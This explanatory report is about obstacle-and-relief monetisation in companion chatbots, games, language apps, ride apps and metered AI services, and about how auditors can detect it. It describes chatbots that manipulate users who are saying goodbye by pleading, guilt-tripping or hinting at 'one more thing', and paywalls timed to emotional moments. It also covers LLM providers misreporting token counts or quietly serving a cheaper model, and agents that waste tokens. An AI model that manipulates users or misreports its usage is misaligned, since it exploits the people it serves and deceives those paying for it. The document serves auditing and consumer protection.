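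| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

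The study describes the largest effect as a boost of "up to 14×". In absolute terms, the hint added about three messages and 82 seconds. Participants in a paid study may have been more patient than people at home.

The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while several of the other replies made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. One participant wrote "Are you threatening me?", which software that counted messages would score as a success. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply and found that three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave.

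A system rewarded for messages would learn to use the hint, which kept people talking longest. A reward that also counted later losses of users would discourage the arm-grabbing reply, but it might not discourage the hint, which did not make people more likely to say they would quit. The hint also does not need a long relationship to work. In another experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

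Like Amazon's cancellation process, the apps made leaving harder but did not charge users to get past the obstacles. The chatbot's hint at "one more thing" would become part of an obstacle-and-relief strategy if users had to pay to find out what it was.

### Paywalls at emotional moments

A complaint about Replika describes something close to creating an obstacle and selling its removal. Chow (2025) reports in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* that three campaign groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the app in January 2025. The groups alleged that a Replika chatbot would send a user a blurred "romantic" picture, and that clicking on it brought up an offer of the premium version. They also alleged that the chatbots suggested upgrading during especially emotional or sexual parts of a conversation.

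Replika's blurred picture resembles Sendit's hidden names because in both cases the company controls the hidden information and sells access to it. But Replika's users know that a chatbot sent the picture, and the complaint, as Chow describes it, does not allege that the picture was fake.

The groups included the Tech Justice Law Project, which in its own summary also accuses Replika's maker of designing the app to make users emotionally dependent (TJLP, 2025). Neither account explains how the app timed its offers. A learning system could have found that emotional moments sell subscriptions, but a fixed rule, such as making an offer whenever a user asks for a picture, could produce much the same result. A complaint of this kind requests an investigation and is not itself a finding. Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment.

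For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues used five companion apps in November 2025, first as new users and then as subscribers. They recorded 276 "dark patterns", meaning designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, intentionally or not. In all five apps, users weren't told that some features cost money until they tried to use them. Paradot, for example, told the user that her companion was forming memories, but showed her a subscription offer when she clicked to see them.

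Rauh and colleagues also told the chatbots that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's chatbot replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". The researchers sent each app only one such message, and their visits were too short to show whether paywalls become more common as a user grows attached, or whether people who seem likely to pay see more of them.

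The account closest to a complete obstacle-and-relief strategy comes from one participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), which studied 16 people who had dated an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. She said that her AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments and that she had to win him back. Her app gave her a limited number of free messages a day, and "when you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast". She then had to pay for more.

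Here the model that writes the replies also influences how quickly the user reaches the limit. If the company trained it on purchases, it could learn to start arguments when a user was running low. But her account does not show that it had learned this. The character's description might have called for jealousy, or the model might have picked it up from romantic fiction. Arguments also use up messages whatever their cause. Stronger evidence would be that the same character argued less with people who had unlimited messages, since arguing with them could not sell more messages.

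The experiments with simulated feedback showed that language models can learn to treat a small group of vulnerable users differently. Outsiders cannot see whether a companion company's training rewards a model for doing so. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, issued in September 2025 to companies that offer AI companions, requires documents on how they make money from each product, including any link they have found between revenue and engagement. It also covers how they trained their models and what they have done to make conversations longer or more frequent. The answers could show whether sales influence the training. But the order is for a study, not an enforcement case, and the agency will publish confidential commercial information only in aggregated or anonymous form.

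### New laws on companion chatbots

Some American states have begun to regulate these tactics. A Washington law signed in March 2026 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots*. Companies will have to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from manipulating minors. The Washington State Legislature's bill lists simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave among the manipulative techniques. The law also covers asking for purchases as though the relationship depended on them, according to the law firm Hunton. Oregon has a similar rule against simulating distress when a minor wants to end a conversation, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

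The rule on purchases would cover a chatbot that told a teenager to pay or lose its affection. The rules on distress fit the pleading replies well, but they may not cover the hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say, because it expresses no distress. These protections are for minors, but De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that the tactics work on adults.

The apps may be sold before regulators act. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company behind Character.AI is in bankruptcy proceedings. A coalition of 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale because the company holds users' private conversations about their relationships and mental health. They are concerned about privacy and safety, but a buyer could also use these records to estimate which users would pay,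 and when.

### Duolingo's hearts and energy

Duolingo, a language-learning app, uses a machine-learning model to adjust the difficulty of its exercises for each learner. Separately, it limits how much learners can do without paying, and in 2025 it began replacing one form of that limit with another.

The old system gave free users five hearts and took one away for each mistake (Android Authority, 2025). Duolingo says this was hardest on beginners, who were twice as likely to run out mid-lesson. Under the new system, every learner starts with a full battery of energy, and lessons drain it even if she makes no mistakes. Nuclear Monster's *Duolingo Switches from Hearts to Energy; Adds Chess* (2025) quotes a report in The Verge that each exercise uses one unit of energy, as does each mistake. Several correct answers in a row restore a random amount of energy.

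The battery recharges in about a day. A learner who does not want to wait can watch a rewarded advertisement or buy a refill with gems, the app's currency. The Duolingo Wiki, a fan site, says that people who pay for a Super or Max subscription have unlimited energy.

An invented example shows how the two limits differ. Suppose the battery holds 25 units, each exercise uses one, and each mistake uses one more. The table ignores bonuses.

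| Share of exercises with a mistake | Average exercises before five hearts run out | Average exercises before the battery runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 24 |
| 10% | 50 | 23 |
| 25% | 20 | 20 |

Energy limits all learners, including the accurate ones whom hearts barely limited, which may help explain why the two sides describe the change so differently. A Duolingo engineer quoted by Nuclear Monster said that users should be able to do more lessons under the new system and that the company's data showed this. The writer at Android Authority, who had used the app for more than 700 consecutive days, quit because of the change. Bonuses for correct answers would narrow the gap between the two systems for accurate learners, by an amount that depends on the size of the bonuses.

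The table also shows that exercises hard enough to raise a learner's error rate from 5 to 10 percent would have halved the amount she could do for free under the hearts system. Under the energy system, she would lose about one exercise, plus any bonuses she missed. A company that wanted to sell relief from difficulty would therefore have had more reason to make exercises harder before the change.

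This arithmetic does not show that Duolingo ever did so. The company's account of energy does not mention the difficulty model, and an app can contain both systems without one being designed to support the other. Showing a connection would require evidence that the model's reward included purchases or advertisements, or that the model gave harder exercises to people who were running out of energy than to similar people who were not.

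The energy system could adapt even if the difficulty model played no part. Duolingo says the system is "being actively tested", so the company could revise the battery's size or recharging speed as results come in. The company says it made the change because more learners finish lessons. It adds that energy helps sustain the free version, which suggests that income matters too, but it does not say how heavily it weighs income when comparing versions.

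### Usage limits and what they cost to lift

Many AI assistants limit free use and sell subscriptions with higher limits. As with free online storage, the limits reflect a real cost, because every answer takes computing power. If a free user sends 40 messages a day and each costs the company a cent, the company spends $12 a month on her. A limit of ten messages a day cuts that to $3, so the limit could easily pass the no-sale comparison.

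This defence justifies a limit only to the extent that the limit reflects the company's costs. Long conversations take more computing than short ones, and a company may need tighter limits when its machines are busy. But if two people put the same load on the system at the same hour, and the software cuts one of them off sooner because she has a deadline and is likely to pay, cost cannot explain the difference.

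If a company shows ads in a free assistant and also sells an ad-free version, the ads raise the same question as Pandora's personalized ad loads. The company may know more than Pandora did about when an interruption would be most annoying, because users tell the assistant what they are working on.

### Why a provider can gain from longer work

Companies also sell assistants and agents by the token, a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes. An agent that works for hours may use millions of tokens. A provider that charges this way can earn more when the agent takes longer or has to try again.

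Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 on computing for each million. If an agent fixes a bug with 200,000 tokens, the customer pays $2 and the provider earns $1.20. If the first two attempts fail and the agent needs 600,000 tokens in all, the customer pays $6 and the provider earns $3.60. The failures earn the provider an extra $2.40, but they may also drive the customer away. If she would otherwise bring in another $80 of profit, a 3-percentage-point increase in her chance of leaving would, on average, cancel the gain.

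A flat subscription reverses the incentive, because the provider pays for every extra token and gains by doing less, perhaps by stopping early or using a cheaper model. Many plans could combine flat and metered pricing by including an allowance and selling more once it runs out. Wasted tokens within the allowance cost the provider money, but they also bring the customer closer to having to buy more, much as arguments with the AI boyfriend do.

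A company's incentive to increase bills does not automatically become part of a model's reward. If engineers train an agent only to complete tasks, a larger bill does not increase its reward. But if the company keeps whichever version earns the most per customer, it could still select a wasteful one, just as population-based training selected cooperative learners. Extra tokens can also improve the work, for example when the agent uses them to check its answer. A large bill is therefore weak evidence of waste unless another version would have done the job equally well for less.

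### Counting tokens that nobody can check

A provider can also overcharge without making the agent do any extra work. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging by the token gives a provider a reason to misreport how many tokens it used, and that users cannot prove, or even know, that it did. The paper does not accuse any company of misreporting.

The trick is possible because the same text can come from different sequences of tokens. A model might write "unbelievable" as two tokens, "un" and "believable", or as four, "un", "bel", "iev" and "able". The customer sees the same word either way, but the second version costs twice as much.

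Requiring a provider to reveal how its model generates text makes it hard for the provider to find the most profitable false count without arousing suspicion, but it can still overcharge. A quick method developed in the study finds a false but plausible count, and running it costs less than the extra revenue it brings in.

Their remedy is to charge in proportion to the number of characters. "Unbelievable" has 12 characters however the model splits it, so the provider would gain nothing by lying about the split to claim more tokens. The profit on individual tokens would vary, but the researchers show how a provider could keep its average margin the same. The provider would still have an incentive to write too much, because a padded answer contains more characters. A customer also cannot count the characters in reasoning that the provider bills for but shows her only as a summary.

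### When a cheaper model answers

A provider could also charge for one model and use another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution and notes that it may be accidental. The replacement might be a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy that stores its numbers less precisely, a modified version or an unrelated model.

A provider that only occasionally substitutes a cheaper model for the advertised one is hard to catch. If the advertised model costs $4 per million tokens to run and the replacement costs $1, sending 5 percent of requests to the replacement lowers the average cost to $3.85. An auditor who sent 200 requests would get about ten answers from the wrong model without knowing which. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies occasional substitution as the hardest to detect and the economically relevant kind, because it saves money while leaving most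 answers unchanged.

An honest provider can also look dishonest if it runs the right model with different randomness settings, hidden instructions or software, usually without telling anyone. *API-TAIL* warns that an auditor who compares the service with a single reference copy of the model will mistake these choices for substitution. The problem is worse for people who use a finished product, since they have little control over its settings. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many existing checks need access that neither customers nor outside auditors have.

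Even proof that a provider secretly uses a cheaper model would usually suggest that it wants to save on computing, which it does whether or not anyone buys an upgrade. The substitution would be part of an obstacle-and-relief strategy only if the provider did it more often because poor answers sell something, such as a premium plan or another paid attempt. One sign would be that customers who seemed likely to upgrade got the cheaper model more often than others who sent the same requests.

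## Auditing from outside with test accounts

An outsider cannot see which customers a company's software rates as likely to pay, but she can create some accounts that look likely to pay and others that do not. If the product gives the first group bigger obstacles, it is responding to signs of a likely sale. Researchers call such accounts "sock puppets" and have used them to study ride prices, social media feeds and advertising.

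A puzzle game might sell coins and also offer extra moves after a loss to players who watch an advertisement. An auditor without access to the game's code or records sees only what a player sees.

### Accounts that differ in one signal

The auditor creates the accounts in pairs, with the same kind of phone, country and starting hour. She tosses a coin to decide which account in each pair will watch every advertisement the game offers and which will refuse them all. The same program plays every account by the same rules, so neither group is more skilled. She then compares how often the two groups win.

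Real players who watch advertisements may be weaker at the game than those who refuse, or more patient, so comparing them would not isolate the signal. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, state the problem formally. Let π be the rule by which an account behaves, *s* a signal the platform can see and *Y* the outcome. The effect of changing the signal from *s*₀ to *s*₁ is

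E[*Y* | *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, π],

where E stands for the average. The behaviour π is the same in both terms, whereas with real people it would usually change along with the signal.

To hold it fixed, they had GPT-4o run 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days in November 2024. The model played 14 invented people, each with 80 accounts. Twenty of the 80 were a baseline, and three other groups of 20 differed from it only in apparent age, gender or location.

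Willingness to pay is harder to isolate than age because an account signals it mostly through actions that can also affect its progress. For example, an account that watches advertisements gets extra moves and reaches later levels sooner. The auditor can allow for this by comparing accounts on the same level and counting only the first attempt, which ends before the game offers any help. A single purchase is a cleaner signal. One group of accounts buys the cheapest pack of coins and never spends them, and all the accounts then play the same way. But software that keeps updating its estimate of who will pay may stop treating an account as a likely buyer if the account never pays again, so the auditor may have to repeat the purchase.

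With an AI assistant, both groups of accounts would send the same requests, and the auditor would count refusals, delays, advertisements per hour and messages allowed before the limit. She should test the product itself rather than a copy. Auditors sometimes build copies of chatbots, but *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that a copy is unlikely to be faithful if they do not know the underlying model or its hidden instructions. A copy would also leave out any use the company's software makes of a customer's payment history.

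### How many rounds it takes

Suppose the accounts that refuse advertisements win 55 percent of their rounds and those that watch them win 50 percent. For win rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of rounds each group needs is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Here the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,600 rounds per group.

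That would be enough if every round came from a different account. Rounds from the same account resemble each other, because the game may have placed that account in an easier or harder version for reasons unrelated to the signal. If each account plays *m* rounds and rounds within an account have correlation ρ, the auditor has to multiply the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Even a ρ of 0.05 means that the accounts' underlying win rates typically differ from the average by about 11 percentage points. With 50 rounds per account, the multiplier is then 3.45.

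| Rounds per account | Rounds per group | Accounts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,320 | 232 |
| 50 | 5,520 | about 110 |
| 200 | 17,520 | about 88 |

Playing four times as long reduces the number of accounts needed per group by only about 22, and no amount of play would bring that number below 80. The auditor can estimate ρ from a pilot in which all the accounts behave alike.

The calculation also assumes that the software responds the same way to everyone who gives the signal. If it makes the game harder for only one in five of them, the average gap shrinks from five points to one, and the audit needs about 25 times as many rounds.

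Morosini and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. Averaged over all 14 invented personas, changing the age, gender or location had little detectable effect on what X's algorithm added to the feed. Two of 18 estimates were statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, but neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. The effects on individual personas went in different directions, and 26 of 252 were significant at that level, about twice as many as expected by chance. Tests of all the personas together also found evidence that the signals had an effect. Because each group had only 20 accounts, Morosini and colleagues treat these results as exploratory and do not rely on any single one.

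An auditor who measures many things will find some differences by chance. With 12 independent comparisons, each tested at the 5 percent significance level, and no real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 percent. She should therefore choose her main measure before she starts. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising on TikTok, says that an audit normally begins with a question, which then determines the accounts' profiles and actions.

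### Checks on timing

The auditor can learn more by looking at when the obstacle changes.

**Just after a purchase.** The auditor picks the round for each purchase at random in advance, so that she doesn't mistake the end of a losing streak for an effect of the purchase. She then compares the change in win rate over the next ten rounds with the change in accounts that bought nothing. With 110 accounts per group, she could detect a shift of about eight percentage points. A lower win rate after the purchase would suggest that the software had marked the account as a payer. A higher win rate while the coins are still unspent would fit the favourable treatment of buyers described in Activision's patent.

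An auditor can test whether a system adds obstacles just before it offers to sell their removal. Many games offer help because the player has lost, so losses come before offers even in a fair game. The auditor therefore needs offers whose timing does not depend on how the account is doing, such as a weekend sale. She can check whether levels are harder in the hours before the sale than in the same hours of other weeks. With an AI assistant, she can send a fixed set of questions and see whether refusals or delays cluster before an offer to upgrade. She should randomize the order so that hard questions do not systematically come just before the offer.

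The hidden Sendit prompt tested whether an obstacle would appear when there was no genuine cause for it. A similar test can work on a real obstacle if the company gives a reason for it that an auditor can check. For example, if an assistant tells one account that high demand is slowing its answers, while matched accounts get instant answers to the same question in the same minute, the reason is doubtful.

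Discounts also depend on a stated fact, the price before the reduction. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) found an Uber rider whose fare had apparently dropped from $82.08 to $65.95, while 40 other people checking the same route saw almost exactly $65.95. Consumer Reports judged 12.4 percent of the discounts on Uber and Lyft to be fake in this way. Uber replied that prices change from moment to moment, so one rider's fare is not the true "original" price of another's. It also said a crossed-out fare labelled "Fares lower than usual" is a comparison with past prices, not a discount.

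### Different treatment is not yet targeting

The best-known outside audit of prices found that a bug was giving customers different prices. For *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015), Chen, Mislove and Wilson wrote a program that imitated the Uber app and ran it from 43 accounts for four weeks, first in Manhattan and then in San Francisco. Every five seconds, the program sent Uber a location for each account and recorded the nearest cars, the waiting time and the "surge multiplier", which raises fares when demand is high.

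They first put all 43 accounts in the same place for an hour, and repeated this in other places. Every account saw the same cars, waits and multipliers. In quiet neighbourhoods at four in the morning, the multiplier stayed at 1, so the accounts were not pushing prices up by watching them. To check that they were not missing many cars, they ran the same method on a simulation built from New York's taxi records, and it captured 97 percent of the taxis.

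In April 2015, accounts in the same area began to see different multipliers. The differences usually lasted 20 to 30 seconds, and about 90 percent of them affected only one account at a time. During each one, the account received the multiplier from the previous five-minute period. When Chen and colleagues reported this, Uber's engineers found that a bug was sending outdated prices to random customers.

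A customer who paid more than her neighbour during one of these lapses could easily have concluded that Uber was targeting her. An audit that assigns the signal at random is much less likely to lead to this mistake, because a random fault would affect both groups about equally.

Companies also deliberately vary their products at random. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports five tests of the grocery service Instacart, in which volunteers filled identical baskets from the same store at the same time. It analysed usable records from 193 of 437 volunteers. About 74 percent of the items had more than one price, and among those items the highest price averaged 13 percent above the lowest. Age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart did not explain who paid more, which fits the company's statement that it assigned customers to price tests at random. Later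 in the month the report came out, Instacart announced that it was ending the tests (Fortune, 2025).

Random tests can lead a company to create obstacles and sell their removal, but they do not target likely buyers while they run. They also make an audit noisier, since a few extra accounts from one group may get the expensive version by chance. Companies seldom announce these tests. *FairFare* (2025), which pooled drivers' ride records, notes that Uber says on its website that it may test prices in ways it does not describe.

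The 2026 ride-price investigation is harder to interpret. In March and April, 174 volunteers checked prices, including prices for 30 routes that they checked remotely at nearly the same time. The median gap between the highest and lowest groups of prices on those routes was 42.4 percent. Consumer Reports did not assign the volunteers any signal. It does not dispute the companies' statements that they do not personalise base fares, but it questions whether market conditions alone could explain such large gaps.

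In its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026), Uber argued that the volunteers had priced different trips. Prices can change within seconds, while a screenshot records only the minute, and two phones side by side can report slightly different locations. A burst of requests for the same route could also have looked like a rise in demand. Experts consulted for the investigation thought a few dozen people were too few to have this effect in large cities. Putting all the accounts in one quiet place, as in the 2015 study, would have helped settle the point.

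The headline figure also depended on the highest and lowest prices. It was 49.8 percent until Uber pointed out that one volunteer had priced rides booked in advance, which usually cost more. Removing that person's five prices lowered the median gap by more than seven percentage points. The gap between the highest and lowest price also tends to grow as more people take part, even if nothing else changes. The difference between the averages of two randomly assigned groups does not tend to grow in this way.

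### What can spoil a careful audit

A system may treat new accounts differently from those of established customers. Morosini and colleagues created all their accounts for the experiment and warn that X may have given more or less weight to profile signals as a result. In a game, an audit that lasts a few days may cover only the easy opening phase that the Monetization Agent gives new players. The auditor can keep her accounts going for weeks, but she cannot reuse them for a new test, because the software may have stored their activity from the last one. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube's recommendations in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once for this reason.

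Test accounts also have difficulty faking long-standing habits. For strategies that take months to appear, the records of real users may be more useful. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and Datta, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK. It found that after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, drivers earned less, waited longer for jobs and gave up a larger share of the fare. The study did not randomly assign drivers to different pricing systems, so other changes over the same period could have contributed to these results. Players could pool their records for a similar analysis.

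The company may also notice test accounts, especially if they play at inhuman speed or all connect from one office. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes giving each account an American home internet address with a matching language and time zone. On X, Morosini and colleagues added human-like pauses and started sessions at random times, but some accounts were still temporarily locked. They found no sign that the losses differed between groups. If a game closed more of the accounts that never pay, the remaining accounts in each group would no longer be comparable. A company could also leave suspected test accounts open and treat them well. Chen and colleagues thought Uber would more plausibly have banned their accounts, but a company worried about a lawsuit might leave them open.

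Terms of service often forbid automated accounts or data collection. Morosini and colleagues consulted a law clinic and cite an American court decision as allowing researchers to break such terms. Such a ruling does not stop a company from closing the accounts, and auditors in other countries would need their own legal advice. The terms can also limit what others can check. Chen and colleagues say Uber's terms prevented them from making their data public. They did not use its driver app because they would have had to sign an agreement not to collect data from it.

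### What a positive result proves

Suppose the test accounts that watch advertisements win 50 percent of their rounds, the others win 55 percent, and a second audit a month later finds the same gap. The auditor has then shown that the game's difficulty responds to watching advertisements, but not that the company makes the game harder in order to sell relief.

Software designed only to keep people playing, like Electronic Arts' system, could produce the same gap if it treated sitting through advertisements as a sign of patience.

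It is equally hard to infer motives from audits of advertising. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an August 2026 study that used 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads in ChatGPT. A company trying to annoy people into buying an ad-free subscription would probably target those with more money, as Pandora's experimental plan tended to do. The finding therefore gives little support to the idea that ChatGPT's ads serve this strategy, but advertisers' choice of audience could have hidden it.

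The auditor can narrow down the reasons by using a signal that suggests money but not patience, such as an expensive phone. She can also imitate the no-sale comparison. Suppose the signal is opening the coin shop often, and she uses parental controls to block purchases on half the phones in each group. If the game is harder for frequent shop visitors only when they can buy, patience is a poor explanation. If it is harder for them either way, she has learned little, because the software may simply ignore whether purchases are blocked.

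A negative result is not conclusive either, because the auditor may have picked a signal that the software does not use, or run too few accounts. Comparing two groups of test accounts also cannot detect an obstacle that is the same for everyone. If a company lengthens every player's wait because skips sell well, both groups will wait equally long.

Establishing the reason for a gap usually requires seeing what the company's software uses and what it is rewarded for. The FTC (2026) announced in October that it was studying personalised pricing and pay. James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the agency ordered nine companies, including Uber, Lyft and Instacart, to document the inputs, tools and procedures they use. Each has 45 days to respond. The orders cover prices and gig workers' pay, not waiting times or difficulty.

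## Auditing from inside with logs and retraining

An auditor with access to a company's software can see what the software is rewarded for, which someone using test accounts can only guess. She can also change that reward, retrain the software, and see whether the obstacles shrink. Suppose she is examining a puzzle game in which software sets the difficulty of each round and the company sells extra moves to players who get stuck.

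### Reading the objective, the actions and the inputs

The auditor first reads the code that computes the reward, because engineers may describe the software as improving engagement when the code adds up purchases. She also checks the period over which the software counts the reward, since this can change the result. In the experiment with easier puzzle boards, spending per round and spending per day moved in opposite directions.

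Next she lists what the software can change. Software that controls only the price of extra moves cannot make a round harder, but software that controls how the pieces fall can, even if nobody calls that setting "difficulty". The Monetization Agent, for instance, controlled difficulty by picking random seeds.

Auditors next examine the inputs, such as past purchases, recent losses and predicted spending. There should be a good reason for giving predicted spending to a system that sets difficulty, although it has obvious uses in a shop.

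An auditor with inside access can check whether one system both sets the obstacle and gets credit for the sale. That credit can be hard to see, because the software that sets a game's difficulty might earn its reward from a "player value" score that a second model computes, mostly from purchases. The auditor therefore has to trace each part of the reward back to the data behind it.

### Drawing the incentives

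A causal influence diagram shows how a system's choices can affect its reward. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues draw one node for the decision, one or more for the reward (which they call utility) and others for everything in between. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into the decision node means that the system knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it chooses.

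Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. In their example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts change a user's opinions, and her opinions affect what she clicks. The recommender may therefore gain by changing her opinions. It has no incentive to control her original opinions, because it cannot affect them. According to the companion paper *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier definition missed this distinction and so overstated agents' incentives.

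The puzzle game has at least two relevant paths:

- difficulty → frustration → buying extra moves → income
- difficulty → frustration → leaving the game → income

Frustration is on both paths to the reward, one through sales of extra moves and the other through how long people stay, so the test would flag it even if the company sold nothing. The auditor learns more by looking at the purchase. If she removes sales of extra moves from the reward, the first path stops at the purchase, unless buying moves also makes people stay longer.

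A second test identifies which variables a system has an incentive to respond to. The auditor first deletes the arrow from any input that would not help the system earn more, given its other inputs. The best policy may respond to a variable only if a path still runs from that variable to the decision. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university's software that predicts applicants' grades. Its inputs include an applicant's school but not her race, and in the example race affects which school she attended. The software therefore has an incentive to respond to race until the university removes school from the inputs. Similarly, a games company could delete predicted purchases from its system's inputs but keep the player's phone model, which may reveal much the same thing.

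A diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is, and it can omit one altogether if an arrow is missing. The auditor can work out some of the arrows from the code, but she needs evidence about players to know whether frustration makes them buy.

### Running the no-sale comparison

Retraining can supply the missing measurement. The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. She copies the live system's training data, algorithm and settings.
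2. She retrains the copy several times without changing anything, to check that it behaves like the live system.
3. She sets the reward for selling relief to zero and leaves the rest of the reward alone. Simulated players can still buy extra moves at the usual price.
4. She retrains this version the same number of times.
5. She gives both versions the same players in the same situations and records the difficulty each one chooses.

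The auditor needs only the software's choices, so no real player has to play these rounds. If the software plans with a fitted model of its players, as the Monetization Agent does, the auditor can keep that model, change the reward and run the planner again.

Take two equally skilled players, one of whom the company expects to buy far more than the other.

| Share of rounds that are hard | Live policy | Retrained without relief revenue | Difference |
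|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely buyer | 40% | 42% | −2 points |
| Likely buyer | 60% | 43% | +17 points |
| Gap between them | 20 points | 1 point | 19 points |

Of the 20-point gap between the players, 19 points depend on the sale. Most of those come from giving the likely buyer harder rounds, but 2 come from giving the other player easier ones. The remaining point may have an innocent cause, such as likely buyers being more patient.

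The auditor should compare how often each player gets hard rounds under the live and retrained policies, as well as the gap between players. If the live policy gave both players hard rounds 60 percent of the time and the retrained one gave both 43 percent, the gap would be zero under each policy, but the sale would still have raised both players' share of hard rounds by 17 percentage points. Test accounts would not reveal this increase.

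Training also involves chance, so two runs with the same reward rarely produce identical policies. If the unchanged copies produced gaps of 17 to 23 points and the no-sale copies produced gaps of −2 to 4, the sale would be a convincing explanation for the gap. If the two ranges overlapped heavily, the auditor would need to do more runs or leave the question open.

The company could fairly object that the software was retrained using only simulated players or records of people playing under the live policy, and that real players might react differently to easier rounds. The best way to answer this is to test the no-sale version on a small random group of real players.

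### Estimating the answer from logs

Sometimes the auditor cannot retrain the software because the company has deleted the training data or retraining costs too much. She may still be able to work out from the logs how players respond to each level of difficulty.

Records of random assignment are the best evidence. If the company once assigned easy and hard rounds at random to a random group of players, regardless of what it expected them to buy, the auditor can measure how difficulty affected their play and advertising income, and work out which rounds would have earned the most without sales of extra moves. Pandora's random advertising loads could support a similar calculation. Many companies instead keep a holdout group, a random set of users who get the old fixed design. Comparing them with everyone else shows what the adaptive software changed, but not whether it made those changes to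 increase sales.

If the live software chose partly at random, she can reweight its records. This is called off-policy evaluation, because it uses decisions made under one policy to estimate the results of another. For a single decision, the estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ [π(*a* | *x*) ÷ β(*a* | *x*)] × *y*,

where *x* is the player's situation, *a* is the difficulty chosen, and *y* is what happened next. β is the probability that the live policy would make that choice, π is the probability under the policy she wants to evaluate, and *n* is the number of records.

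Suppose *y* is the income from a round, excluding sales of extra moves. It averages 5 cents after an easy round and 4 cents after a hard one. The live policy gives likely buyers hard rounds 60 percent of the time, and the auditor wants to estimate *y* for them if that fell to 43 percent. She weights each hard round by 0.43 ÷ 0.60, or 0.72, and each easy one by 0.57 ÷ 0.40, or 1.43. The estimate is 4.57 cents a round, against 4.40 cents under the live policy. The lower income under the live policy makes sense if sales of extra moves more than replace it. Poor training could also explain the loss, so she should check whether it is concentrated among likely buyers.

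### When those estimates fail

Reweighting cannot reveal the effect of an action the live policy never took. As *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) explains, the method needs records of every action the new policy might take, and the probability that the live policy would choose each recorded action. If the software always gives likely buyers a hard round after three losses, the logs contain no evidence of how they would respond to an easy one. The probabilities may also be missing if staff made the decisions by hand.

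Long sequences cause another problem, because the weights from each round are multiplied together. Over ten rounds, a likely buyer who got only easy rounds would count as about 35 players, while one who got only hard rounds would count as 0.04. Over 100 rounds, records from a million players would provide about as much information as records from a dozen players actually given the new policy. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) reports good results from reweighting in its experiments, but those used short sequences and policies that often made the same choices.

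The estimates can also be badly wrong if the software used information that the logs leave out. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) compares this to a doctor who chooses treatments using facts missing from the medical records. For example, half of a game's players may have just opened its shop, which the software detects but the logs do not show.

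| Players | Given a hard round | Stay after an easy round | Stay after a hard round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the shop | 80% | 95% | 90% |
| Did not open it | 20% | 80% | 70% |
| Everyone, as the logs show it | 50% | 83% | 86% |

Hard rounds drive away players in both groups, yet they seem to keep people playing in the combined logs because the software gave most of the hard rounds to shop visitors, who were likely to stay anyway. An auditor who trusted the combined logs would conclude that software with nothing to sell would also have chosen hard rounds, and would clear the company.

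More data would not help an auditor whose logs are incomplete. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows that when researchers estimate the old policy's probabilities from such logs, the usual checks can miss the resulting bias. She can calculate how much the answer would change if the missing information had a given influence, but she has to choose the size of that influence herself. Requiring the company to log every input and probability from now on is safer.

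### When revenue is not in the reward

Software can learn to create obstacles and sell their removal even if the company excludes purchases from its reward. For example, the company might reward retention but count a paying player's return as ten returns by a non-paying player. Setting the reward for sales to zero would then change nothing, so the auditor has to weight all players equally before retraining.

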